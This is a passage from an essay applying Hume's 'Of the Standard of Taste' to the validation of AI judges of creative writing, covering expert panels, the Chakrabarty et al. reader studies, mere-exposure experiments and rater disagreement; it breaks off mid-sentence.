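Hume makes allowances for old customs in a poem, such as kings cooking their own dinners, but not for moral faults. If a poet describes vicious conduct without signs of disapproval, Hume calls this a real deformity in the work, and he finds it even in Homer. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to take the viewpoint of the original audience, who may have admired the conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search for a standard of taste leads to the problem of deciding which disagreements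 are blameless and which come from prejudice.

A test based on agreement can mislead when the whole panel shares a blameless preference. Five well-read critics, all aged twenty, might all prefer love poems to reflective ones without any of them being prejudiced or careless. An AI judge that matched them would have learned what suits twenty-year-old readers, but its users might mistake its scores for judgments of quality.

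A similar problem arises when a panel must choose between two equally good works. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, reports that Jerrold Levinson, a leading modern defender of Hume's approach, holds that ideal critics may prefer different works among those they consider equally good. The majority's choice between two such works would show only which temperament was more common on the panel. An AI judge that chose the other work would get a lower score even though it had made no mistake.

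### The argument for trusting a judge that matches a panel

Researchers who rely on a validated judge seldom spell out why agreement with experts should count as evidence of quality. Hume's essay suggests an argument that would justify it:

1. The joint verdict of ideal critics is the standard of quality.
2. A well-chosen expert panel approximates that verdict.
3. A judge that matches the panel on a sample will match it on the works it is later used on, and for the same reasons.

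Therefore, the judge's verdicts approximate the standard.

Premise 1 is a philosophical claim about what quality is or how we can know it. Premise 2 concerns the people on the panel, and premise 3 concerns the model. An agreement figure is direct evidence about only part of premise 3, because it shows that the model's verdicts matched the panel's on the sample but not why.

The reasons matter even on the original sample, because two good approximations can combine into a poor one. Let r₁ be the correlation between the panel's scores and the ideal critics' verdict, and r₂ the correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's. The correlation between the judge and the ideal critics can then lie anywhere in the range

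r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.80, this is 0.64 ± 0.36, or anything from 0.28 to 1.00. To see how the extremes arise, suppose that the panel's score for each work is 0.8Q + 0.6B. Q is the ideal critics' verdict, and B is a prejudice that the panel shares, such as a liking for long stories. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. The following three judges all match the panel equally well:

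| What the judge responds to | Correlation with the panel | Correlation with the ideal critics |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone (Q) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The panel's scores, copied with random errors | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mostly the shared prejudice (0.28Q + 0.96B) | 0.80 | 0.28 |

If both correlations were 0.70, the bottom of the range would be −0.02, so a judge could match a decent panel fairly well and have no correlation with quality. Nothing in the formula makes this worst case likely, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out.

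The calculation works only if there is an ideal verdict to correlate with, as premise 1 requires. Philosophers have disputed that premise on several grounds.

### Does the verdict make a work good, or only show that it is?

Premise 1 has two readings. On the constitutive reading, a work's goodness consists in the approval of ideal critics, so there is no further fact for them to get wrong. On the evidential reading, the work is good for some other reason, and the critics reliably detect its goodness. Riggle notes that Levinson, who thinks a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences, prefers the evidential reading.

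Hume's text gives some support to each. He calls the joint verdict the standard itself, but he also writes of qualities in objects that nature has fitted to please us, which a critic may or may not detect. On a third interpretation, between these two, a story is beautiful because it would please ideal critics if they read it, just as cork is buoyant because it would float if somebody put it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Hume held this view, since he denies that verdicts of taste are true or false. The view would still suit users of reward models, which score texts that no critic has read, because the scores would then be predictions of how critics would respond.

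On the constitutive reading, a judge that always matched the ideal critics could not be wrong about quality. The same is not true of a judge that always matched a panel of actual people, who may lack delicacy or share a prejudice. Amabile's definition of creativity gives actual observers a similar authority if they know the domain, but Hume reserves it for critics with all five qualities. Researchers who rely on the constitutive reading therefore need a strong case for premise 2.

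On the evidential reading, a panel is like a measuring instrument, and may sometimes be wrong where a judge is right. Counting every disagreement with the panel as an error would then penalise a judge that noticed something the panel missed, like the taster in Hume's story who noticed the iron in the wine. To tell such a judge from a bad one, researchers would need evidence from outside the panel, such as a fault that the judge can point to and others can check.

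Scholars also disagree about whether Hume's critics are real people. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, takes them to be perfect evaluators who never disagree. Stephanie Ross thinks they exist and, according to a PopMatters review of her book, adds two traits to Hume's five. If Ross is right, researchers could in principle recruit such critics and should expect some blameless disagreement among them.

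If Shelley is right, no panel contains an ideal critic, and researchers have to infer what one would think. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that we are unlikely to know this reliably even about an ideal version of ourselves. A person's character and life history affect how they appreciate art, and refining their taste would change that character in ways that are hard to foresee.

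Immanuel Kant held that praise from a hundred people is no ground for judging a work beautiful, and many philosophers still think people must experience a work themselves before judging it. Robson points out that this requirement conflicts with the test of time, which relies on earlier critics' reports. He keeps the test and rejects the requirement. Anyone who uses a panel's ratings as evidence of quality has to agree with him, since an AI judge passes on other people's verdicts to users who may never read the works.

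### The charge of circularity

A long-standing charge against Hume is that he explains nothing, because he defines good art as what good critics approve of and good critics as those who approve of good art. Peter Kivy (1967), in *Hume's Standard of Taste*, found the charge partly right. Hume's good critic needs practice, which means experience of beautiful things, and comparison, which means comparing degrees of excellence. Kivy argued that we must already know what is beautiful or excellent to check that a critic has either.

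The other three qualities break the circle, in Kivy's view, because people show them outside art. We can recognise good sense in someone's conversation, and fairness in how they treat others. Delicacy is harder to recognise, but in an earlier essay Hume connected delicate taste with "delicacy of passion", a strong emotional sensitivity to the events of life. Kivy suggested that we could look for this sensitivity and infer that someone who has it probably has delicate taste as well.

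Windsor thinks that Kivy's reply fails for delicacy, the quality that matters most. Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for the sorrows that delicacy of passion brings, which would make little sense if people with delicate passions usually had delicate taste already. Windsor instead avoids the circularity by starting with the test of time, which identifies some great works without help from ideal critics. Rules drawn from those works then help show who notices beauties and faults that others miss. Practice and comparison don't make the account circular, because they require experience of many works, including bad ones, rather than a prior list of the excellent ones.

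Windsor discusses a simpler defence by Jeffrey Wieand, who argued that circularity affects how we find ideal critics, not whether they exist. Their verdicts might therefore make works beautiful even if we could never identify the critics. Windsor answers that this would leave us with no reason to believe in a standard. The defence also would not help researchers, who have to decide whom to invite to a panel.

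A research team can make the same circular argument. If it recruits only people who prefer stories from famous magazines to amateur ones, the panel's ratings can't show that the magazine stories are better, because the screening has already decided the result. Selecting people by their years of reading or writing avoids this problem, although those years are better evidence of practice than of delicacy.

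Kivy saw a further problem, which he called a regress. If Smith defends a poem by citing a critic, Jones can reply that the critic lacks good sense. "Good sense" describes the critic but also expresses approval, so the dispute over whether the poem is good becomes a dispute over whether the critic is good, which may be just as hard to settle by facts. Windsor replies that we can test good sense and fairness against facts outside art, but he accepts that this leaves open why they are the right qualities for judging art.

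Hume thinks everyone will agree on the marks of a good critic. But Windsor mentions some plausible exceptions, such as dance music that people may appreciate best while intoxicated, and the critic Clement Greenberg, who avoided repeated study of a painting before reaching a verdict. Windsor therefore suggests replacing Hume's single standard with several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own marks of a good critic. An AI judge validated on literary fiction would then have no authority over fantasy or song lyrics unless a panel from the relevant world had tested it too.

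### Why anyone else should care what ideal critics like

Levinson asked in 2002 why anyone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics like, even if we could identify them. He called this the "real problem" with Hume's essay. Someone who enjoys Thomas Kinkade's popular paintings may see no reason to exchange them for Caravaggio's just because people with different sensibilities prefer his.

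Levinson starts his answer with the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. He argues that their long and wide appeal makes it reasonable to suppose they have high artistic value. Ideal critics are the people who can appreciate those works to the fullest, which qualifies them as guides to other works. Their preferences therefore indicate where richer experiences are available, so anyone who wants such experiences has a reason to take notice and to develop their own taste.

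This gives a reason only to people who could come to share the critics' experiences, and developing such a taste may make them lose some of their individuality. Riggle explains that as people approach the ideal, their preferences become harder to tell apart. Levinson replies that such people could still choose differently among equally good works and would experience the same works in different ways. Riggle finds these differences too slight to preserve a distinctive aesthetic personality, but also doubts that we have any specifically aesthetic reason to preserve one.

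On Levinson's account, a high score from a validated judge would mean that a work can reward people who learn to appreciate it, not that the next reader will enjoy it. The two can differ sharply, as in the poetry study, where non-expert readers tended to favour the beginners' poems. A publisher that wants to know what will sell therefore needs different reference labels from a teacher who wants to know what is worth learning to read.

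A bare score also leaves out part of what makes critics useful. Hume observes that many people who would miss a fine passage on their own can enjoy it once someone points it out. Readers given only a score learn that there is something to find but get no help in finding it.

The philosopher Noël Carroll goes further and treats the ideal critic as redundant in Hume's theory. One argument for this view starts from Hume's claim that certain features of works naturally please people when nothing interferes. Readers could therefore remove the interference themselves by rereading, comparing other works and setting aside their prejudices. The theory would then need only the features and the readers' own responses, and critics would at most save readers time.

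Windsor thinks critics are needed to judge a work as a whole, which rules about separate features cannot do. A viewer who notices the oversized hand in Caravaggio's painting learns little from it about how good the whole picture is. Someone has to weigh the hand against everything else, and Hume gives no formula for doing so.

If Carroll is right, researchers should spend less effort on matching overall verdicts and more on checking whether a judge finds the relevant features. For example, they could ask it to name the passage where an ending fails, so readers can check for themselves. But if Windsor is right, a judge could pass all these checks and still need testing on how it weighs features against each other. A critic's overall verdict may be the only available comparison for that test.

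### Taste as a mark of class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a different explanation of why cultivated people agree. In *Distinction* (1979), he argued that taste marks social class. People raised with education and leisure acquire "cultural capital", meaning knowledge and manners that bring status, and a "habitus", meaning lasting dispositions that feel natural to them. They are at ease with difficult music or painting and mistake this ease for a personal gift. Their preferences also set them apart from people who lack the same upbringing.

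Hume's essay is open to this criticism. The practice and comparison he requires of a critic take time, and his labouring contemporaries had little of it. He writes that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and Windsor notes that the works Hume treats as models of excellence reveal Western classical tastes. Hume would call the resulting differences in taste defects in untrained people, whereas Bourdieu holds that trained people have only learned the preferences of their class.

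The lasting reputation of great works does not prove that certain features naturally produce admiration. *Does "Great" Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014) describes some theorists who infer this from the artistic canon, and even from all-time film charts. But schools and museums also teach each generation which works to admire, and if the same classes control those institutions for centuries, a work could pass the test of time with their help.

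Defenders of Hume can reply that the origin of a taste does not show whether it is mistaken. Music lessons cost money, but they may teach a child to hear harmonies that are really there. When Robson says that critics have undervalued works because of the artist's class, he assumes that those works had value that the critics missed. A follower of Bourdieu might answer that such reassessments only show another group's taste gaining influence. A further question, which Katai raises in a thesis on Hume and Bourdieu, is whether people can overcome the dispositions of their upbringing, and whether they should.

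If Bourdieu is right, premise 1 is false, because there is no standard of quality for critics to set or detect, only the preferences of groups with more or less power. A judge validated on a panel from one class would then apply that class's taste to everyone's work. It could still be highly reliable, since a shared upbringing makes raters agree. Agreement within a single panel cannot show whether Bourdieu or Hume is right, because both predict that similarly trained critics will agree. Agreement between critics of very different classes and countries would be better evidence for Hume, especially if they had not attended the same kind of school.

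## Whether a panel of experts meets Hume's conditions

Premise 2 of the argument for trusting a validated judge is that a well-chosen panel comes close to the verdict of ideal critics. Researchers rarely check whether their panelists have the five qualities on Hume's list. They recruit by degree, job or publication, which are better evidence of some of these qualities than of others.

### What a credential certifies

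*Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, a paper on using computers to score the creativity of stories, used a fairly typical panel. Five of its ten experts had a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing and three had a doctorate in English. The other two had long experience publishing their own work and assessing students' writing.

Such credentials are fair evidence of practice. MFA students spend much of their time criticising one another's drafts, and a doctorate in English requires a great deal of reading. The credentials are also fair but limited evidence of comparison. Someone who has read both weak drafts and great novels knows works of very different merit, but may know little about romance or science fiction. Completing a demanding course also suggests some good sense, although many people with good sense never take one.

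The evidence of delicacy is weaker. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, used the same people as writers and judges, reasoning that a good writer is probably a good reader too. That is plausible, but a person can have one skill without the other. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, cite the psychologist David Perkins's view that most people are better at criticizing work than producing it. If so, a panel of writers leaves out many good readers. Also, an editor who accepts a poem is judging only the poem, not the poet's ability to notice small faults in other people's poems.

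None of the usual credentials is evidence that an expert is free from prejudice. A degree may even count against it, since people on similar courses can pick up similar preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the 28 experts in the 2025 study more fully. They were diverse in race and gender, which guards against some biases, but they were all aged between 25 and 35, and all but one had completed or were taking an MFA, mostly in fiction. They also all lived in the United States, because the university could not easily pay anyone abroad.

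Hiding the makers' names prevents prejudice for or against them, but it doesn't stop judges from preferring a certain kind of sentence. Kaufman and colleagues warn that qualified judges who agree with one another may still apply inappropriate standards or have "a biased agenda".

### What experts and general readers prefer

The 2025 study gives direct evidence of what expertise changes, because experts and general readers judged the same pairs of passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered it, meaning that they put their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance. (Tuhin Chakrabarty also led the Torrance study of 2023.)

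Five doctoral students in English literature selected 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and described each one's style. For every author, three of the 28 experts wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, the description of the style and an outline of the new passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI passage.

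Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written which passage, and no expert judged their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Readers chose which passage was better written. For a separate question about style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

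In a second round, the researchers made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the author's complete works, except for the passages the writing tasks were based on. Each version wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human passages for that author. Three experts and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs.

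The study reports its results as odds ratios, meaning the odds that readers chose the AI passage divided by the odds that they chose the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, its odds are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the human passage's odds are 42 to 58, or 0.72, so the ratio is about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passage.

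| AI method and question | Readers | Odds ratio | AI passage chosen | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
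| Fine-tuned, style | Experts | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, style | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, and the study reports the other percentages. Percentages are easier to interpret because this kind of odds ratio makes preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human writing in the first round as six- to eight-fold, but the experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

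The experts and general readers had opposite preferences on the quality of the prompted models' writing. A research team that validated an AI judge against general readers' preferences would therefore have scored it higher for favouring passages that the experts usually rejected.

The experts also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did. Their kappa was 0.41, the same as the mean in the Torrance study, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Two general readers picked the same passage little more than half the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary more.

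Despite the low figure, the general readers did not choose at random. For choices between two options, kappa is roughly the reliability of a single reader, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a whole group. This is 0.68 for three experts and 0.62 for nineteen general readers, so the general readers' average opinion was nearly as stable as the experts', and it favoured the AI. Expertise had changed what the readers liked as well as how consistently they liked it.

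The readers also had to explain their choices in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, often remarking that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images or sentence structures, and about how these served the meaning. This is some evidence of delicacy, but writing courses also teach the vocabulary of criticism, so the experts may have noticed more than general readers or only been better at describing what they noticed.

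### The reversal after fine-tuning

After the AI was fine-tuned, the experts preferred its passages on both quality and style. Their preference was strong on style but modest on quality, where the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices favouring the AI was about 52% to 63%. General readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin than the experts did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether signs of machine authorship could explain the experts' choices. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the odds that an expert would choose a passage fell as its Pangram score rose, by a factor of 6.3 for style and about 7.5 for quality from the bottom of the scale to the top. General readers did not show this dislike of passages with high scores.

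The link between detectability and dislike disappeared after fine-tuning, partly because so few of the fine-tuned passages had high detectability scores that experts had little to react to.

The detector's scores do not show whether the experts objected to real faults that machine prose often has, such as clichés, or recognised a familiar machine manner and marked it down for that reason. The researchers estimated that the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and that all three stylistic features they tested accounted for 25% in total. The remaining three-quarters could come from faults they did not measure or from a prejudice against machine writing.

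Hume's idea of comparison could explain experts' dislike of machine prose without treating it as prejudice. A phrase that seems fresh the first time can seem stale after a hundred encounters. Experts who have read a lot of machine prose may therefore be right to find its habits tiresome, but this defence works only if they would dislike the same habits in a human author's work.

The reversal is evidence against a prejudice in favour of colleagues or human writers. The experts' peers wrote the human passages, and many of these peers came from the same few programmes, yet the experts more often chose the fine-tuned model's work. If loyalty affected the blind verdicts, it was too weak to decide most of them. The result leaves open whether the experts share a taste for the kind of prose that wins prizes, because the models were trained on that kind.

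Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them that AI had written some of the passages they had preferred. Many lost confidence in their own taste. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and others now valued the process and intention behind writing more than the finished page. A critic may have good reasons to care how a work was made. But if panel members change their criteria when they learn who wrote a passage, their blind and informed verdicts measure different things, and researchers need to decide which an AI judge should match.

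### Poets and students rating the same poems

Cseh and Jeffries criticised a study in which students rated over 200 poems. Kaufman and colleagues ran that study to find out whether cheap raters could replace expensive ones. They asked 205 college students to spend ten minutes writing a "SciFaiku", a haiku about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. All the poets had answered a notice on a website for former members of a poetry workshop.

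In the original paper, the students' reliability of 0.94 drops to 0.58 when adjusted to a panel of ten, compared with 0.83 for the poets. Cseh and Jeffries incorrectly give the students' adjusted figure as 0.53. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the adjusted figures imply a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and 0.12 for a single student, so one poet's judgments predicted other poets' judgments much better than one student's predicted other students'.

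The average ratings of the two groups correlated at only 0.22, and random error explains little of why the correlation was so low. Dividing 0.22 by the square root of the product of the two averages' reliabilities, √(0.83 × 0.94), estimates the correlation without random error, which is still only about 0.25. The students therefore shared a standard, but it was largely unrelated to the poets'.

The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.5 against the poets' 3.1. The instructions called for roughly equal numbers of poems at each level, which would give an average of about 3.5. The paper also lists a highest student average of 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6. The students' data may contain an error, so the difference in average ratings is less trustworthy than the low correlation.

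How much experts' ratings differ from other people's depends on the art form and on the kind of experience the raters have. *Brief Report: Rater-Domain Interactions in the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009) notes evidence that novices come closer to experts when they judge fiction than when they judge poetry. In one of Amabile's studies of children's collages, which Kaufman and colleagues summarise, artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and at 0.44 with those of psychologists. They also describe a study of students' art in which the scores of experts and interested non-experts were related for originality, but not for craftsmanship or quality. A panel of enthusiasts might therefore be an acceptable substitute for experts on one criterion but not on another, even for the same works.

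None of these comparisons can show that the experts' ratings were better, because none had a measure of quality independent of anyone's taste. Kaufman and colleagues treat experts as the final arbiters of what is creative in their field, so they count the students' disagreement as a reason not to use students. That is reasonable if one already accepts premise 2, but it is not evidence for that premise. A follower of Bourdieu could say that the poets' workshop had simply taught them the same preferences.

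The most eminent experts may not be the best choice. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that teachers who regularly read beginners' poems might judge such work better than prize-winning poets. This fits Hume's requirement of comparison, since a poet who reads mostly excellent poems has little practice ranking poor ones. AI judges often have to score many mediocre texts, so researchers testing them may find writing teachers more useful than famous novelists.

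### Whether practice improves taste or only breeds liking

Credentials are good evidence of practice, but practice counts in a critic's favour only if it improves judgment. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things simply because they have encountered them before (the mere exposure effect). If that is all practice does, experts may agree because they have read the same books.

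The psychologist James Cutting proposed in 2003 that mere exposure helps keep works in the artistic canon. Cutting took 66 Impressionist pictures linked to the painter and collector Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with a similar picture by the same artist. A search of Cornell University's libraries found 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books. Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that had been reproduced more often, whether or not they recognised it. Children's preferences showed no relation to the number of reproductions.

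This pattern has two possible explanations. People may come to like pictures they see often, or publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often. Children had seen fewer art books and did not share the adults' preferences, which seems to favour the first explanation. But Hume would also expect children to miss merits that experienced viewers notice.

An experiment by Cutting separated the two explanations more directly. As Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) recount in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Cutting briefly showed undergraduates famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often. These students later chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not been shown the pictures. Both groups chose among the same paintings, so the extra exposure must have affected the choices.

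But all of Cutting's pictures were by accomplished painters. Repeated viewing might have helped the students see real merits in them, in which case a bad painting would not benefit in the same way. Meskin and colleagues tested this with works by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whose popular pictures many critics despise. People who had seen Kinkade's paintings repeatedly liked them less, but this did not happen with Millais's. The researchers concluded that the effect of exposure depends on the quality of the work.

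Accounts of the Millais result differ. The University of Leeds news release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked Millais's paintings more after exposure. In their joint account, the researchers claim only that liking for Millais's paintings did not fall as it did for Kinkade's. That is enough to show that familiarity does not always increase liking, but showing that practice helps people appreciate good work would require the stronger claim in the news release.

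Something other than artistic quality could also explain the Kinkade result. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018) showed 115 participants neutral and unpleasant pictures, some of which had already appeared too briefly to be consciously noticed. Earlier exposure made the unpleasant pictures seem more repulsive. Exposure may therefore strengthen people's initial reactions, which would explain why liking for Kinkade fell if viewers disliked the paintings from the start. However, a landscape that strikes someone as tasteless is very different from a repulsive photograph.

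Comparing only two painters is another weakness, because Kinkade's and Millais's works differ in many ways besides quality. Meskin and colleagues planned further experiments and considered using Armen Eloyan as an example of bad art, but dropped the idea after they began to like the paintings more. Leaving out "bad" paintings that become more likeable with exposure makes the next experiment more likely to find that bad paintings become less likeable.

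Together these experiments suggest that familiarity can change preferences, though not always in a work's favour. They measured how much people liked pictures after short periods of viewing. Expert readers spend years discussing and comparing works, which gives them more chances to notice faults but also makes them very familiar with a particular canon. Long practice is therefore some evidence of good judgment, especially when a critic has read widely, but it is weaker evidence when the whole panel has read the same books and is rating imitations of them.

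### Whether a language model could be the ideal critic

If human panels fall short of Hume's conditions, a model might meet them better. A 2025 essay on an online forum argues that large language models may be the closest thing yet to Hume's true critics. A model has processed far more literature than anyone could read, which would give it practice and comparison. It can detect subtle patterns of diction and rhythm, which resembles delicacy. It also has no friends or rivals among authors, and no personal history to set aside.

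The case for AI judges is strongest on Hume's condition of comparison. A human panel can hardly include someone who knows the poetry of every major language, whereas a model has been trained on at least some of each. But this breadth does not guarantee good judgment, since the models that failed as judges in the Torrance study had also been trained on enormous amounts of text. Later AI judges have done better, but more training text cannot be the whole reason, because the amount was already vast in 2023.

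One objection is that Hume's critic judges by feeling, and a language model may have no feelings about a poem. The essay's answer is that what matters is how well a critic's verdicts fit wider human responses. Models learn from the results of human feeling, such as which poems people quote and which novels they praise, so their output can reflect the responses of many readers.

This answer works on the evidential reading of premise 1, where the critic is a kind of instrument, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without feeling warm. On the constitutive reading, a work is good because ideal critics approve of it, so a model that only predicts their approval adds nothing to the standard. The model could still be useful, provided its predictions are accurate for new poems, which have no reputation for it to repeat.

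Inherited bias is a more practical objection. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people who assess AI output apply standards that museums and art critics developed for particular social purposes, including a European view of other cultures' art. Their essay is about human judges, but a model that learns from the same criticism can pick up the same standards. They also observe that people tend to define the human as the opposite of the algorithmic. An AI judge trained on their verdicts could learn to penalise anything that looks mechanical.

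The forum essay replies that models have biases but not prejudices in Hume's sense, because they have no attachments, and that further training can make them more neutral. But Hume also counted judging a foreign work by local customs as prejudice, and a model can learn those customs from text without being attached to anyone. Further training can correct a bias that developers know about, but someone has to decide which verdicts are neutral, and that person may be prejudiced too.

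Some prejudices are easier to find in a model than in a panel member. Researchers can ask a model to judge the same poem a thousand times, changing only the author's name or nationality, and measure whether the scores change. They can't do this with a human critic, who would remember the poem. The test only covers prejudices that the researchers have thought of.

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) makes a related claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developers use to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Karim suggests that by combining the preferences of thousands of raters, this method is "effectively industrializing Hume's standard".

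The comparison with Hume depends on who the raters are. Karim calls each one "presumably an expert in the domain" but offers no evidence. Hume's standard came from a few true judges, not from a count of everyone's preferences. In the 2025 study, experts and general readers preferred opposite kinds of passage, so training a model on the general readers' choices would have moved it away from what the experts valued. Adding more general readers would only have given a more precise measure of their preference.

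Karim's own experiment shows that ordinary ratings may reveal little about separate qualities. 117 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, rated four models' answers to three everyday requests: explaining an economic concept, drafting an email to a manager and planning a holiday. They scored clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality separately, but a single underlying factor accounted for 63% of the variation. Clarity and prose quality were almost equally strongly related to this factor. Karim concludes that the participants saw one general "goodness" and no separate quality of beauty.

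Hume's delicate critic can tell apart the ingredients of a mixture, which these raters mostly did not do. But an email to a manager has little beauty to notice, and good prose in an email may mostly mean clear prose. The same raters might have made finer distinctions between poems.

Developers could also hire poets and critics as raters, which would bring the method closer to what Hume had in mind. The model would then learn the experts' preferences, including any prejudices they shared.

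## What disagreement among experts means

Experts on the same panel often disagree, as the readers in the Torrance study did on many individual tests. A reference label doesn't show this disagreement, and the information it leaves out depends on why the experts disagreed.

### Noise, error and taste

Suppose the last page of a story reveals that its narrator has been lying, and one critic passes the ending while another fails it. The second critic may have been tired and would pass the same ending tomorrow, in which case the disagreement is noise. Or the critic may have made an error, missing the earlier hints and taking the last page for a careless contradiction, and would probably change the verdict after seeing the hints. The critic may also have noticed every hint but dislike endings that trick the reader. That is a difference of taste, and Hume thought some such differences blameless.

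Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement is noise. Classical test theory puts everything that separates one critic from the others into a single term, e. If critics rate the same works twice, researchers can split that term in two:

X = T + P + N

T is still the average score that all critics of the same kind would give a work. P is one critic's lasting difference from that average for that work, and N is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Two critics have only T in common, so their scores correlate at var(T) / var(X). A critic's first and second scores also share P, so they correlate at (var(T) + var(P)) / var(X). If two critics correlate at 0.40 and each critic correlates with their own later scores at 0.75, then 40% of the variation is shared, 35% is personal but lasting, and 25% is noise.

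Repeat ratings can't separate error from taste, because a critic who misses irony today will probably miss it again next month. To tell the two apart, researchers need the critic's reasons. If a critic writes that the last page contradicts the first, others can check that against the text. A complaint that a trick ending is obvious and gimmicky reflects taste, not a misreading. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, since people may leave out what moved them or invent a justification afterwards, but a stable pattern across many works makes them more credible. If a critic describes trick endings correctly in a dozen stories and marks down every one, taste is the most likely explanation.

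### Experts who disagree with themselves

Critics tend to remember a story and what they thought of it, so it is hard to get a second rating that isn't influenced by the first. It is easier to serve judges the same wine twice without their knowing. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle.

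Only about a tenth of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. When one judge awards gold and another bronze, their tastes may not differ, because either might have given the other's score to the next glass from the same bottle.

The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If readers of fiction are similar, an AI judge should match experts' rejections more easily than their praise. Readers' judgments may be less noisy than the wine judges', though, because tasting 30 wines in a row probably dulls the palate more than reading dulls judgment. The experts in the Torrance study answered each question about a story only once, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was noise.

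### Schools of judgment

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, the classic study of disagreement over writing, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make them agree, because they wanted to see how people grade when nobody controls the grading.

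The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. With 53 grades per paper, a few unusual ones can fill most of a nine-point scale, so the correlation is a better guide to how far two readers typically differed.

More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The researchers looked for patterns in the rest using factor analysis, which identified groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. They found substantial agreement about general merit, along with five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. Haswell's (2014) review essay on Diederich's work, *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and "flavor".

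The same readers sided with one another on paper after paper, which noise would not produce, so the schools point to lasting differences. Some of these differences could still be shared blind spots, such as noticing spelling and overlooking ideas. The number of schools is also uncertain, because this kind of analysis can find groups that arose by chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found a large common factor and three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays, and warned that the groups might be accidental. Chance is a less likely explanation for the five schools that Diederich and colleagues found, because their sample was much larger.

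Averaging grades hides such schools. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean grade of 53 readers whose grades correlate at 0.31 has a reliability of about 0.96. A researcher who reported only the reliability would seem to have found near-perfect consensus.

### Profiles of individual readers

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for lasting preferences in individual readers. They combined five existing sets of ratings, including those from the Torrance study, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of themes and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model on every pair of stories the reader had scored differently, to predict from the differences in features which story the reader had scored higher. The features that most influenced the model's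 predictions served as the reader's profile.

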